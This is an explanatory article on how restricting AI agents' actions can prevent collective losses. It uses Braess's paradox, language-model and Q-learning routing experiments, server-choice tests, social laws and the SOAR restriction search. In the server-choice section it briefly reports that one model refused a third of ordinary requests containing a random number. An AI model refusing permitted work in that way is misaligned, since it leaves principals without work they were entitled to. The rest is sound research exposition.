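# Restricting what AI agents may do to prevent collective losses

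## How removing an option can leave everyone better off

An AI agent is a software system, today usually built on a language model, that takes actions on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal. For example, an agent might book flights for a traveller or fix bugs in a company's code. An agent's action space is the set of actions it is able or allowed to take. A restriction is a rule or technical limit that removes actions from that space, whether or not the agent would otherwise choose them.

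Many restrictions on AI agents guard against an agent's own mistakes. Restrictions can also help when many agents, working for different principals, share a resource such as a road network, a server or a market. Each agent can serve its principal well while the group produces a result that every principal dislikes. In some of these cases, taking one option away from all the agents leaves every principal better off, including those whose agents used it most. A small traffic network shows how this can happen.

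A game is any situation in which several parties make choices and each party's result, called its payoff, depends on the others' choices as well as its own. On a road, the payoff is usually travel time, which each traveller wants to keep low. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no party can gain by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium need not be good for anybody. Social welfare is a separate measure of how well the group does. It is often the sum of the payoffs, and it depends on whose payoffs are counted. The example below counts only the 18 travellers, so the sum leaves out the people who live beside the road.

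### Eighteen travellers and a free bridge

The network comes from a laboratory experiment by Rapoport, Kugler and colleagues (2009), in *Choice of routes in congested traffic networks*. Eighteen travellers must get from an origin to a destination, either through junction A or through junction B. Each route has a narrow stretch, which costs each user 10 times the number of travellers on it, and a wide stretch, which costs each user 210 regardless of traffic. The narrow stretch comes first on the route through A and last on the route through B.

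A traveller whose route has n users therefore pays 10n + 210. If nine travellers take each route, everybody pays 300. Anyone who switched would be the tenth user of the other route and pay 310, so the even split is a Nash equilibrium. An uneven split is not an equilibrium. With 11 travellers on one route and 7 on the other, for example, someone on the busier route pays 320 but would pay 290 after switching.

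Now a free bridge that traffic never slows opens from A to B. It joins the two narrow stretches, so a traveller who crosses it avoids both wide ones. Suppose one traveller on the route through A crosses the bridge. The first narrow stretch still has nine users and costs 90. The second now has ten and costs 100. The traveller pays 190 instead of 300, but the nine people on the route through B now pay 310 each, even though they have changed nothing.

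Other travellers then start using the bridge too. A traveller on an old route uses one narrow stretch, while a bridge user uses both. If k of the 18 travellers take the bridge, the numbers on the two stretches add up to 18 + k, so each bridge user's cost is 10 × (18 + k). The table shows the costs as more travellers take the bridge, with the rest split evenly between the old routes.

| Travellers on the bridge | Each bridge user pays | Each other traveller pays | Total for all 18 |
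|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 300 | 5,400 |
| 2 | 200 | 310 | 5,360 |
| 6 | 240 | 330 | 5,400 |
| 12 | 300 | 360 | 5,760 |
| 18 | 360 | – | 6,480 |

Once 12 people have moved, bridge users pay 300, the same as everybody paid before the bridge opened. The other six still gain by moving. At junction A, a traveller can take the wide road for 210, or the bridge and then the narrow stretch beyond it, which never costs more than 180 because the network has only 18 travellers. The same comparison holds for the route through B. The bridge saves its user at least 30 whatever the other 17 do, so using it is a dominant choice. All 18 end up on it, and each pays 180 + 0 + 180 = 360. No traveller can do better by switching back alone, because either old route would then cost 390.

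The last person to move saves 30 but adds 10 to the cost of each of the 17 others, 170 in all. Closing the bridge returns everyone's cost to 300. This is a Braess-like loss, in which an added option changes the equilibrium to one that is worse for every agent.

Real people behave roughly as the arithmetic predicts. Rapoport and colleagues had some groups play 40 rounds without the bridge and then 40 with it, and other groups the reverse, and the order made no difference. Choices varied a good deal from round to round, but when the bridge was open, play moved slowly towards everyone crossing it, even though the subjects' earnings fell sharply. On average, 14.8 of the 18 subjects used the bridge, according to figures reproduced in *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (Goodyear, Guo and Johari, 2025) for comparison with language-model agents on the same network.

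*Degrading network capacity may improve performance* (Gisches and Rapoport, 2010) tested whether more information about other players changes which routes people take. The experiment put 180 students, in ten groups of 18, on a larger network where two free links raise the equilibrium cost from 190 to 240. Five groups saw everybody's choices and payoffs after each round, while each student in the other five saw only the traffic and cost on her own route. Over 60 rounds, full information gave a group some chance to keep its members off the harmful links by punishing anyone who used them, but aggregate choices converged to the equilibrium under both conditions. Several other experiments reviewed in the paper found weaker, though still statistically significant, support for the harmful effect of adding links.

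### Why ignoring the bridge does not help

A new option can leave people worse off when other people's choices change what the existing options deliver. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Harmful Options* (2008) gives the sensible rule that an ideally rational agent should never do worse by having more options, since someone who now chooses X can keep choosing X when offered a worse alternative Y. The rule assumes that X still delivers what it did before, as it does for a lone decision-maker. On the road, however, a traveller who ignores the bridge gets 390 instead of the old 300, because the other 17 have filled both narrow stretches.

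So the traveller's own extra option does no harm. Give the bridge to one traveller only, and that traveller pays 190 and is delighted. The harm comes from the other 17 having it too. Each traveller gains from a closure because it binds the others, and pays for this by being bound as well. (Yudkowsky limits the rule to idealised agents for a separate reason: real ones spend computation on evaluating a longer menu. That loss could strike a driver on an empty road.)

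*The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks* (Youn, Gastner and Jeong, 2007) points out that closing a link can never shorten the best travel time a planner could arrange, though it may well shorten the travel time at a Nash equilibrium. The planner could always have left the link empty. *The Braess Paradox* (Nagurney and Nagurney, 2020) likewise stresses that the paradox occurs only where users choose their own routes, never under central routing. A coordinator, meaning one agent that serves all the principals at once, would not need to close the bridge. It could send two travellers across and bring the total down to 5,360, slightly below the total with the bridge closed. Whether that is an improvement depends on how outcomes are judged, since 16 people would each face 310 so that two could face 200.

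A Braess-like loss occurs only if the option is attractive to each agent individually, using it burdens others, and the agents cannot commit to avoiding it. If crossing the bridge had taken 120, the first person to try it would have had a trip of 310, longer than the old route, and gone back. If traffic did not slow the narrow stretches, bridge users would not delay anyone else. And if the 18 could sign a binding agreement to stay off the bridge, each would sign, because otherwise their trip takes 360. Without an agreement, a traveller who avoids the bridge adds 30 to their own trip and shortens everyone else's by 10.

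Like the travellers in the road network, the two suspects in the prisoner's dilemma need a way to commit. Each gains by informing on the other, but both end up worse off than if they had kept quiet. The 2025 paper *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* puts both cases in one family of games and observes that the players could reach a better outcome if they could convince each other not to be selfish, or if something forced them not to be. The road network also shows why removing an option can help, because the same travellers with the same aims do well until a new option is added and badly afterwards.

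Even when these conditions hold, removing an option helps everyone only if the burdens add up to more than the savings, which depends on the number of agents. With 10 travellers on the same network, all of them cross the bridge and each pays 200, compared with 260 without it. With 44 travellers, the narrow stretches are so full that the first person to cross would pay 450 instead of 430, so nobody uses the bridge. Nagurney and Nagurney report the same pattern for the network in which the paradox first appeared, where it arises only at intermediate levels of traffic. A closure that helps everyone at one level of traffic can therefore hurt everyone when traffic is lighter.

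### Braess's result and the limit on the loss

The German mathematician Dietrich Braess published the original example in 1968, after a seminar by W. Knödel the year before, in a paper that Braess, Nagurney and Wakolbinger (2005) translated as *On a Paradox of Traffic Planning*. According to Nagurney and Boyce's (2005) *Preface to "On a Paradox of Traffic Planning"*, Braess worked out the main concepts of traffic equilibrium without knowing the existing literature. In his example, six vehicles split evenly between two routes and take 83 units of time each. A new link then creates a third path that takes 70 while no one uses it. Drivers shift until two vehicles use each path, and all six take 92. The new path is not the best choice regardless of what others do, but everyone is slower once a third of the drivers take it. Braess later wrote on his web page *A Paradox on Traffic Networks* that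 this is "not a real paradox" and merely counterintuitive. Some evidence from cities suggests the same effect. For example, traffic flow improved when New York closed 42nd Street for Earth Day in 1990. However, Gisches and Rapoport describe the field evidence as mostly anecdotal.

In *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, Roughgarden and Tardos (2001) proved a limit on how much a group can lose this way in networks where the travel time on each road is a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to traffic. Total travel time at equilibrium is then at most 4/3 of the lowest total that any planner could achieve. A version of Braess's network reaches this limit. One unit of traffic splits between two routes and takes 3/2 units of time, and adding a link that takes no time to travel raises that to 2.

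To prove the 4/3 bound, suppose that a road with traffic x takes each user ax + b to travel. A traveller choosing a route considers only ax + b, but a planner minimising total travel time must consider 2ax + b, because each extra user also delays everyone already on the road. If the equilibrium traffic on every road is halved, the planner's figure becomes ax + b, where x is still the original traffic. This is the time travellers faced at equilibrium, so the halved pattern is the best way to route half the travellers. Its total travel time is at least a quarter of the equilibrium total. However the other half are routed, each of them adds at least the equilibrium travel time, so together they add at least half the equilibrium total. The best possible total is therefore at least three quarters of the equilibrium total, which means the equilibrium total is at most 4/3 of the best possible.

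The bound limits the damage from leaving agents unrestricted, so it also limits how much a ban can recover. With linear costs, no set of closures can cut total travel time by more than a quarter. In the 18-traveller network, closing the bridge cuts the total from 6,480 to 5,400, a reduction of one sixth.

The theorem makes two assumptions that matter for AI agents. The first is that each traveller is a negligible share of the traffic, which is not true of 18 travellers. For a finite number of equal-sized users who each take a single path, *The Price of Routing Unsplittable Flow* (Awerbuch, Azar and Epstein, 2005) shows that the worst-case ratio under linear costs is 2.5. The second assumption is that costs are linear. If costs can be any increasing function of load, Roughgarden and Tardos show that the ratio has no upper limit. In a standard queueing model, for example, a server's delay is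 1/(u − x), where u is the server's capacity and x the load, so delay rises steeply as the load nears capacity. A few hundred agents sending requests to one busy service may therefore be much further from the optimum than traffic examples with linear costs would suggest.

Theoretical results suggest that such losses are fairly common. Steinberg and Zangwill concluded in 1983 that, under reasonable assumptions, the paradox is about as likely to occur as not. Valiant and Roughgarden proved in 2006 that in very large random networks with linear costs, some closure would almost certainly help. These results concern model networks and do not identify which road to close.

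### Four kinds of restriction

Closing the bridge is the bluntest way to restrict travellers. There are four main ways to restrict AI agents, all of them used in existing systems.

A prohibited action is one that agents may not take at all. A company might let its coding agents edit software but forbid them to delete the live customer database. A rate limit caps how often or how much an agent may act in a given period, just as online services limit the number of requests an account can send per minute. A protocol rule governs the order, form or timing of the messages and commitments that agents exchange. On many shared software projects, a coding agent has to propose a change and wait for approval before it enters the common code. A shared interface is a tool or platform through which agents all act on a resource, and its design can make some actions impossible. Scheduling agents that all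 book through one calendar tool may see only the free slots, so no two of them can take the same hour.

In the road example, a prohibition would close the bridge and a rate limit would set a quota of crossings. A shared interface could be a navigation service that all 18 travellers rely on and that never offers the bridge. A protocol rule would work if it let the travellers exchange conditional promises to stay off the bridge, each binding only once all 18 had signed. Having them announce their routes one after another would not help, because the bridge is better for each traveller whatever the others announce. In practice these kinds of restriction overlap, and a shared interface is often where a prohibition or a quota takes effect.

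Restrictions also differ in what happens when an agent tries the forbidden action. A hard block, which researchers on multi-agent systems call regimentation, makes the action technically impossible. A penalised rule leaves the action possible but uses detection and a penalty to enforce the rule. On the bridge, a concrete barrier is a hard block, and a no-entry sign with a camera is a penalised rule. In software, an agent whose login lacks permission to delete the database cannot delete it. An agent can buy up concert tickets against a site's terms, but its principal may then lose the account.

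The difference changes the game that the agents play. With a barrier, the 18 travellers face the two-route network again, and the even split at 300 is again an equilibrium. With a sign, they can still use the bridge, and the rule holds only if the fine, multiplied by the chance of being caught, outweighs the 110 that a lone rule-breaker would save. A toll relies on a similar comparison, but it allows the crossing for a fee. A line in an agent's prompt telling it to keep off the bridge, with no check behind it, is neither a hard block nor a penalised rule, because the agent can still cross and neither it nor its principal is penalised if it does.

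## Which collective losses AI agents produce, and which a restriction can cure

Language-model agents can produce a Braess-like loss. In the main experiment on this question, the agents that followed their own interest most accurately lost the most. Goodyear and colleagues put 18 agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4o on the 18-traveller network for 40 rounds, in separate runs with and without the bridge. A language model keeps no memory from one call to the next, so each prompt had to include a record of earlier rounds. The experiment varied that record in three ways. It was either the full transcript of the agent's past prompts and answers or a short summary. It showed either everyone's past routes or only the agent's own, and either the agent's payoffs or its regret, which is how much more it would have earned on the best route if everyone else had chosen as they did.

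The table gives the average number of agents on the bridge under each of the eight combinations, against 14.8 for the human subjects.

| Record of past rounds | Own routes, regret | Everyone's routes, regret | Own routes, payoff | Everyone's routes, payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 17.71 | 17.36 | 15.90 | 10.88 |
| Full transcript | 17.52 | 9.90 | 8.25 | 4.74 |

An agent's regret figure measures what it would have saved by taking the bridge, but not the delay its crossing would cause others. Agents with a short, clear record of their own regret therefore nearly all crossed, at a cost of about 358 each by the network's formula. The average cost would be just under 300 if five agents crossed and the rest split evenly among the other routes.

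The groups that stayed off the bridge seem to have done so because of reasoning errors rather than restraint. From an informal reading of the agents' explanations, Goodyear and colleagues report that agents with raw payoffs dwelt on the risk of congestion, agents with everyone's routes sometimes followed the crowd by mistake, and agents with full transcripts often looked only at the last round. With better reasoning, more agents would have crossed. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), which connects game theory with machine learning, notes that a worse result after adding actions does not necessarily mean that training has failed, because it may be the new equilibrium.

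The runs without the bridge show how much closing it would have helped. Agents with summaries put about 40% of their traffic on the less-used of the two routes, for an average cost of about 304. For the summary groups that had nearly all crossed the bridge, that is most of the gain the theory predicts. Agents with full transcripts tended to crowd onto the same route, leaving only about 15% on the other, and their average cost was at least 344. Closing the bridge would probably have done little for the full-transcript groups that already mostly avoided it.

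This experiment used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and Goodyear and colleagues call for tests on models trained to reason at length. A stronger model should find the dominant choice more reliably. It might also forgo that choice for the group's sake, which this experiment cannot rule out.

### Agents that learn by trial and error

Reinforcement-learning agents try actions and come to favour those that earn the highest rewards. In the simplest version, Q-learning, an agent on a road network keeps updating an estimate of the travel time on each route. It usually takes the route with the lowest estimate and occasionally picks one at random. In *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning*, Carissimo, Nagler and Nax (2025) ran 100 such agents for 100,000 rounds on the Braess network in which the new link raises everyone's equilibrium travel time from 1.5 to 2.

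Under many settings, the agents' average travel time kept dropping suddenly towards 1.5 and then rising slowly back towards 2, rather than settling at 2. This happens because each agent updates only its estimate for the route it has just taken, so its estimates for the other routes become outdated. When everyone is on the new link, all three routes take about the same time, and small differences between outdated estimates can send many agents back to the old routes. The new link then becomes fast again and slowly refills. *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* likewise reports that 100 Q-learners did much better than the equilibrium.

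It would be a mistake to rely on this improvement over equilibrium, because Carissimo and colleagues find that little or nothing of it remains once designers choose their agents' learning rates for themselves. The group did best when every agent learned fast, moving its estimate about 60% of the way to the latest travel time after each trip. But if all the others learn that fast, the designer of a single agent does better with a rate of about 1%, which averages out the noise the others create. If all the others learn slowly, a fast learner gains, so no common rate is stable.

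Data about other routes has a similar effect. An agent always gains by using travel times from routes it did not take, but when all the agents use them promptly, the cycles stop and the group returns to the equilibrium. The data feed is in this respect much like the bridge, since each agent is better off with it and the group is better off if nobody has it. Carissimo and colleagues suggest that a traffic authority might slow the feed down. (They also point out that in a market, cycles of this kind could mean that sellers' algorithms keep prices high, so what helps the agents may hurt their customers.)

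The losses do not always fall evenly. *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* (Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos, 2026) simulated 200 Q-learning commuters, half from each of two starting points, on a network where a new link raises the total equilibrium cost from 300 to 400. With equal learning rates, the total settled between those figures and neither half did consistently better. When one half learned faster, it kept a lasting advantage after the link opened, and the advantage was largest when the ratio of learning rates was five to one. The total cost was about the same, so an average over all the agents would not have shown this inequality.

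Faster learners did better in the simulation by Michailidis and colleagues, whereas Carissimo and colleagues found that a single slow learner does better than a population of fast ones. At least two differences between the set-ups could explain the conflicting results: Michailidis and colleagues changed half the population at once, and their agents explored less over time. For now there is no general rule about which agents gain from a harmful option, so anyone planning to remove such an option should measure the effect on each group of principals.

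Many networks have no harmful option. Michailidis and colleagues also modelled the Amsterdam metro, where selfish route choice is as efficient as central planning. Opening the North–South line cut the total equilibrium cost from 9,700 to 7,349, and a hypothetical further line would cut it to 6,648, so closing either line to prevent a Braess-like loss would make journeys worse.

The loss also depends on agents having separate aims. In *A Multi-Agent, Policy-Gradient approach to Network Routing*, written around 2001 and posted online much later, Tao, Baxter and Weaver (2025) trained routers on a version of Braess's original example. Each router was rewarded for shortening the trip times of all packets in the network, not only its own. The routers learned to leave the extra path empty and so avoided the loss. Agents that work for rival principals have no such common reward, and a principal has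 little reason to pay for an agent that takes everyone else's delays into account.

### When similar agents make the same choice

In the losses described so far, agents crowd onto an option because it is best for each of them. Agents can also crowd onto an option that is plainly bad for them. In such a correlated-choice loss, similar agents with similar information make the same choice, even when one of them could gain by choosing differently.

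The clearest example comes from *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026). Fifty agents built on GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, chose each day between two identical roads. A road used by n of the N drivers takes 20 + 80n/N minutes, so an even split gives everyone 60 minutes. Drivers who tossed coins would average 60.8 minutes.

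Each agent saw its own last five trips and, in most conditions, a daily traffic message. With no message, the agents that had been on the slow road switched together the next morning, found the other road crowded, and switched back. The average trip took 96 minutes. A report of the previous day's travel times on both roads reduced the average to 71 minutes, and a tip naming the less crowded road reduced it to 64. When the researchers added a warning to the tip that many drivers were expected to see it and switch, so the recommended road might become congested, the average rose to 95 minutes.

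About 96% of the agents now stayed on one road. The warning had led them to expect a rush to the other road, but the rush never came because nearly all of them responded by staying put. At a split of 47 to 3, a trip on the crowded road took 95.2 minutes, and an agent that switched alone would have taken 26.4. Few switched, even after 100 rounds. The outcome was therefore not a Nash equilibrium, since an agent correctly pursuing its own interest would have switched.

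Ezaki and colleagues then gave the warning to only some of the agents, while the rest got yesterday's travel times. In groups of 20, the average travel time was 65 minutes when five agents were warned, 71 when none were, and 95 when all were. About 70% of agents chose the emptier road when given only the travel times, which is too many, and only about 4% chose it when warned, which is far too few. With roughly 70% of agents unwarned and 30% warned, about half of the group would choose that road.

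It is less clear how far this extends to other models. With Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, the warning added only about 3 and 5 minutes, and neither model got stuck on one road. Letting GPT-5.4 mini reason before answering cut its average under the warning from about 92 minutes to between 70 and 75. But better reasoning may not solve the problem, since the newer GPT-6 Luna, at its default reasoning setting, got stuck in all ten runs, including the five in which it saw the tip without the warning. All these results call for caution because every prompt asked the agents to consider how other drivers might react, which may have encouraged this second-guessing.

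People did much better, averaging about 62 minutes in twelve groups of 20, both with the travel times and with the tip and warning. Some people consistently followed the message and others consistently avoided it, and these habits roughly cancelled out. The agents had almost no such variety. Under the warning, 98 of 100 followed the tip less than a tenth of the time.

In another 24 groups, people and agents shared the roads, and all had the tip and warning. The table shows the average travel times in minutes.

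| Agents among the 20 drivers | People | Agents | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61.3 | 61.2 | 61.3 |
| 10 | 57.2 | 66.5 | 61.9 |
| 15 | 43.5 | 80.2 | 71.0 |

As the agents kept avoiding the recommended road, people increasingly took it. This brought the group average far below the 96 minutes of an all-agent group, but nearly all of the remaining loss fell on the agents. All 240 agents averaged at least 60 minutes. If these had been real agents, the people who delegated the choice to them would have borne that loss.

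Very small groups can fail in the same way. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) had three or four agents decide repeatedly whether to draw on a resource that could serve only one or two of them. Random choice at the right rate would overload it between 26% and 31% of the time. Groups of smaller models overloaded it 54% of the time, and groups of larger models 73%. This is stronger evidence that both do worse than random choice than that larger models do worse than smaller ones. The evidence on size is weak because the runs also differed in other ways and most of the models are now old.

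### Idle capacity and the value of different inputs

Agents can waste capacity by making correlated choices even when no warning about other drivers prompts them to guess at one another's behaviour. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave each agent one job to finish before a deadline and a choice of two servers. Server A had failed and recovered, but the status report still listed it as down. In the main test, nine agents had one decision left. Server A could finish six jobs and server B two, so the group could complete up to eight.

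All nine agents saw a record showing that A had just served a request. Groups built on GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 then sent all or nearly all their valid requests to A. They completed about six jobs and left B idle. Groups built on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite sent two thirds of their requests to B, the smaller server, and completed 4.88 jobs on average. The record was correct, and each agent that chose A had drawn a reasonable conclusion from it. But when the other eight agents chose A, the ninth had a two-in-three chance of success there and would have been certain to succeed at B.

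Agents with identical prompts choose with identical probabilities. If nine agents choose independently, they can average at most 7.40 jobs, which happens when each has a 74% chance of choosing A. If each agent looked only after its own job and knew the capacities and the number of rivals, then in equilibrium each would have an 81% chance of choosing A, and they would average 7.29 jobs. Equilibrium play would therefore have recovered most of the loss here, whereas on the bridge network it causes the loss.

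Telling the agents how many rivals they had did not solve the problem. Haiku still chose A every time. Adding a private random number to the prompt, with no instruction on how to use it, helped some models. To find out why, Ezaki and colleagues used the same set of numbers in two ways, giving all nine agents in a group either the same number or different ones.

When agents in a group were given different numbers, Sol completed 7.25 jobs on average, compared with 6.00 with no number and 5.12 when the whole group shared one. Gemini also reached 7.25, up from 5.04 with no number and 5.50 with a shared one. The overall share of requests going to A was almost the same whether the numbers were shared or different; the only change was whether agents in the same group had something to set them apart. A designer cannot assume that an arbitrary difference in the prompt will work, because Haiku ignored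 the numbers, Luna barely responded to them, and in a related test Opus refused a third of the requests that contained one.

An explicit rule worked more reliably when it told every agent where to go. One rule sent agents with numbers below 0.22 to B and everyone else to A. Sol and Haiku followed it exactly and completed 7.46 jobs, falling short of eight only because the number of agents below the cut-off varied by chance. A looser rule sent agents with low numbers to B and let the others choose. It raised Haiku's total from 6.00 to 7.33 but lowered Luna's from 6.25 to 5.25, because more than half of the Luna agents that could choose also went to B.

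Crowding is harmless when there is enough capacity or time to finish all the work. With six jobs left instead of nine, all of them fit on A. With nine jobs and a second round, agents whose requests A rejects can try again and still finish in time. In both cases Haiku sent every request to A and lost nothing. A monitor should therefore count unfinished work, since agents can make the same choice without causing a loss.

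### Telling the two losses apart

These losses look alike from the outside because in each one many agents crowd onto one resource and the group does badly. Two tests can tell them apart. The first is whether one agent could gain by leaving the crowded option while everyone else's choice stays fixed. The second is whether the loss goes away when that option is removed for everyone.

| Situation | Can one agent gain by leaving? | What happens if nobody has the option? |
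|---|---|---|
| 18 travellers on the bridge | No, it would pay 390 instead of 360 | Everyone pays 300 |
| 47 of 50 agents on one of two roads | Yes, it would save 69 minutes | Everyone takes 100 minutes |
| Nine agents sending jobs to server A | Yes, its job would be certain to finish | At most two jobs finish |

If no agent can gain by leaving an option and removing that option cures the loss, the loss is Braess-like and a ban is a sensible remedy. If an agent can gain by leaving and removing the option makes things worse, the agents are failing to spread out, and a ban takes away capacity they need. In the two-road example, closing either road puts all 50 drivers on the other, where the trip takes 100 minutes instead of the original 95. Agents that fail to spread out need different information or different assignments. An assignment is also a restriction, but it differs between agents.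 Barring half the drivers from one road and the other half from the second would give everyone a 60-minute trip.

Some bad equilibria fail the second part of the test. Suppose 60 drivers choose between a road that always takes an hour and a road that takes as many minutes as it has drivers. All 60 can end up on the second road, taking an hour each, and none can save time by switching. Closing either road would still leave everyone with an hour's drive. Limiting the second road to 30 drivers would halve the time for those 30 without slowing the others. The loss comes from overuse of a good option, which calls for a cap or a charge.

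It is also safer to run the agents without the option than to calculate what ideal agents would do. Closing the bridge lowers the cost to 300 only if the travellers then split evenly between the two old routes, which similar agents can fail to do. A split of 16 to 2 would cost 354 on average, barely better than the 360 with the bridge open, and a split of 17 to 1 would cost 371, which is worse. A group of near-identical agents may therefore need both a ban on the harmful option and some way of dividing themselves among the remaining options.

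## Choosing which actions to prohibit

The 18-traveller network has only one candidate for removal, the bridge. An AI agent with access to a company's files, messages and payment systems may have hundreds of possible actions, and the harmful one may look as useful as the bridge did. A designer needs a way to choose which actions to remove and a test of whether removing them has helped. Early research on this problem assumed that agents simply obey the rules, and later work added agents that pursue their own interests within those rules.

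### Rules that keep every goal within reach

*On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) asks how robots with different programmers could share one space. A single programmer could plan every robot's movements, but would have to revise the plan whenever a robot joined or left. The robots could instead negotiate whenever two were about to collide, but in a crowded space they might do little else. As a compromise, Shoham and Tennenholtz proposed a social law, a set of prohibitions that every robot obeys, such as a ban on driving on the left of a path. Each programmer gives up some possible plans and in return can rely on the other robots to avoid the prohibited actions.

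In one test case, robots on a square grid move one square at a time towards destinations they receive at random moments, and two robots collide if they occupy the same square. A law against all movement would prevent collisions, but no robot would reach its destination. Under a better law, every robot follows one fixed circuit through all the squares. The robots never collide, even if they cannot see one another, but on a 100-by-100 grid a robot may need almost 10,000 steps to reach a neighbouring square.

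If robots can see the squares around them, a looser law works. It lays a coarse grid of one-way streets over the fine one, with the direction alternating from one street to the next. Robots enter a junction in the order they reach it, make only a few turns, and follow a prescribed pattern inside each block. On a large grid with few robots, a trip that would take a lone robot t steps takes at most about t + 2n steps. A robot crossing n squares may take three times as long as on an empty grid, but its programmer still decides where it goes and in what order.

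In the general model, each agent has a set of possible states and a set of actions. A constraint bans an action in every state where a given condition holds. On the grid, for example, one constraint bans moving left along an odd-numbered street. A social law is a set of constraints, with at most one for each action. The law also affects the outcomes of permitted actions, because it limits what other agents may be doing at the time. A car turning left at a junction might crash if others drive as they like, but it will complete the turn if they have to give way.

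The designer then lists the states that agents may need to reach, called focal states. A law is useful if an agent in any focal state has a permitted plan that is certain to reach any other focal state, whatever the other agents do within the law. A law can fail this test by banning too few actions, which lets other agents block the plan, or too many, which leaves the agent without a plan.

Finding a useful law is NP-complete, so a proposed law is easy to check, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. In the proof, each step of an agent's plan works only if the law bans certain other actions, so choosing a consistent set of bans amounts to solving a standard logic puzzle. The search becomes manageable under extra conditions. One is that an agent's state consists of a few components, such as a robot's position and the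 angle of its arm, each depending on only a few rules. A slow search may also be acceptable if the agents and their surroundings stay the same, because the designer then needs to run it only once.

This test of usefulness is too weak for Braess-like losses. Every traveller can reach the destination whether the bridge is open or closed, so both networks pass. The model has no payoffs, so it has no equilibria to compare. It also assumes that agents obey the law whether or not they have a reason to.

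### Scoring a restriction by its worst equilibrium

*Socially Optimal Non-Discriminatory Restrictions for Continuous-Action Games* (Oesterle and Sharon, 2023) added payoffs to the problem. In its model, a restriction is the set of actions that remain allowed, which is the same for every player. Each player pursues its own payoff within that set. The designer scores the outcome with a measure of social welfare, which in the paper's examples is the sum of the players' payoffs.

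If the designer could restrict each player differently, the problem would be trivial, because the designer could produce any outcome by leaving each player a single action. Oesterle and Sharon also regard equal treatment as a matter of fairness. They compare equal and separate restrictions in a two-player version of Braess's network, where each player picks a, b or c. Without restrictions, both pick b and earn 1 each. If the designer bans b for both, one player picks a, the other picks c, and each earns 2. Separate restrictions could raise the total from 4 to 5 by forcing one player to use b and the other a, but the first player would then earn all 5.

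A restricted game may have several equilibria, and the designer cannot choose which one the players reach. Oesterle and Sharon therefore score a restriction by its worst equilibrium. This score is a guaranteed minimum if the players reach an equilibrium, but the 50 language-model drivers on two identical roads failed to reach one.

The search method SOAR (Socially Optimal Action-Space Restrictor) applies to actions that are numbers on a scale, such as a price or a quantity.

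1. Allow every action and find the worst equilibrium.
2. For each action that players use in that equilibrium, create a candidate restriction by removing a small interval around the action.
3. Find the worst equilibrium under each candidate, and save the candidate if it scores higher than any restriction so far.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every new candidate until no actions are left, then return the best restriction saved.

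SOAR can skip most possible restrictions and look only at those that remove at least one action that players use in the worst equilibrium. If the designer bans only other actions, players have no new alternatives, so still no player can gain by switching. The worst equilibrium therefore survives, and the score cannot rise.

Removing such an action may still make things worse. *RAISE the Bar* (Oesterle, Grams and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which both players choose c and earn 4 each. If c is banned, both choose b and earn 2 each. SOAR therefore has to find the new equilibrium after each removal.

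Oesterle and Sharon prove that SOAR finds the best restriction if the intervals are small enough, every restricted game has an equilibrium in which players do not randomise, and a subroutine always returns the worst such equilibrium. The designer must also know all the payoffs in advance. Each action has to be a single number, which suits a bidding agent better than one that chooses among software tools. Avoiding correlated-choice losses requires players to do different things, and Oesterle and Sharon say a uniform restriction is unlikely to be enough in such cases.

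### Two sellers and their buyers

The Cournot game, economists' standard model of two competing sellers, shows what such a search can find. Each seller chooses how much to produce at a cost of 12 per unit, and the price is 120 minus their combined output. A seller who expects the rival to produce q earns the most by producing 54 − q/2, so in the only equilibrium each produces 36. The price is then 48, and each seller earns 36 × (48 − 12) = 1,296.

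Suppose a rule caps each seller's output at 27. Each would like to produce more, since the best reply to 27 is 40.5, so both produce exactly 27. The price rises to 66 and each seller earns 27 × (66 − 12) = 1,458. Neither could earn this much by cutting its output alone, since a seller who cut to 27 while the rival stayed at 36 would earn only 1,215.

The cap bans three quarters of the range from 0 to 108, beyond which even a lone seller would lose money. Banning only the outputs between 27 and 54, a quarter of the range, is almost enough. When the rival produces 27, a seller's profit is highest at an output of 40.5 and falls equally on either side. Outputs of 27 and 54 are equally far from 40.5, so a seller earns no more by producing 54 than by producing 27. Larger outputs earn less, so the designer doesn't need to ban them.

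If the ban covers only the quantities between 27 and 54, a seller whose rival produces 27 earns the same by producing 27 or 54. Three equilibria then exist, and in two of them one seller produces 54 and earns 1,458 while the other produces 27 and earns 729. Their combined profit of 2,187 is below the 2,592 they earned with no restriction. Extending the ban to 55, for example, removes those two equilibria. The table shows the effects of other bans, using the equilibrium conditions that Oesterle and Sharon derive.

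| Outputs banned | Equilibrium outputs | Profits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36 and 36 | 1,296 and 1,296 |
| Between 33 and 37 | 37 and 37 | 1,258 and 1,258 |
| Between 30 and 40 | 30 and 40 | 1,140 and 1,520 |
| Between 27 and 55 | 27 and 27 | 1,458 and 1,458 |

All three bans remove the original equilibrium, but only the widest helps both sellers. The narrowest leads both to produce more, and the middle one helps one seller at the other's expense. A designer who tried a narrower ban first and saw a poor result might wrongly conclude that no ban would work.

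In tests on markets of different sizes, SOAR's restrictions raised combined profit by about 12.5%, which matches the theory. The number of times SOAR had to calculate an equilibrium grew with the square of the range of outputs, whereas the theoretical limit grows exponentially. Based on a curve that Oesterle and Sharon fitted to their data, this market would need about 98,000 such calculations.

Prohibiting a quarter of the range is not typical. In a two-player version of Braess's network, each player divides its traffic between routes, and one parameter sets how attractive the selfish route is. At one value of this parameter, the best restriction leaves each player a single permitted choice and raises the total payoff from 32 to 34. Whether a 6% gain justifies removing all choice depends on how much users valued having a choice.

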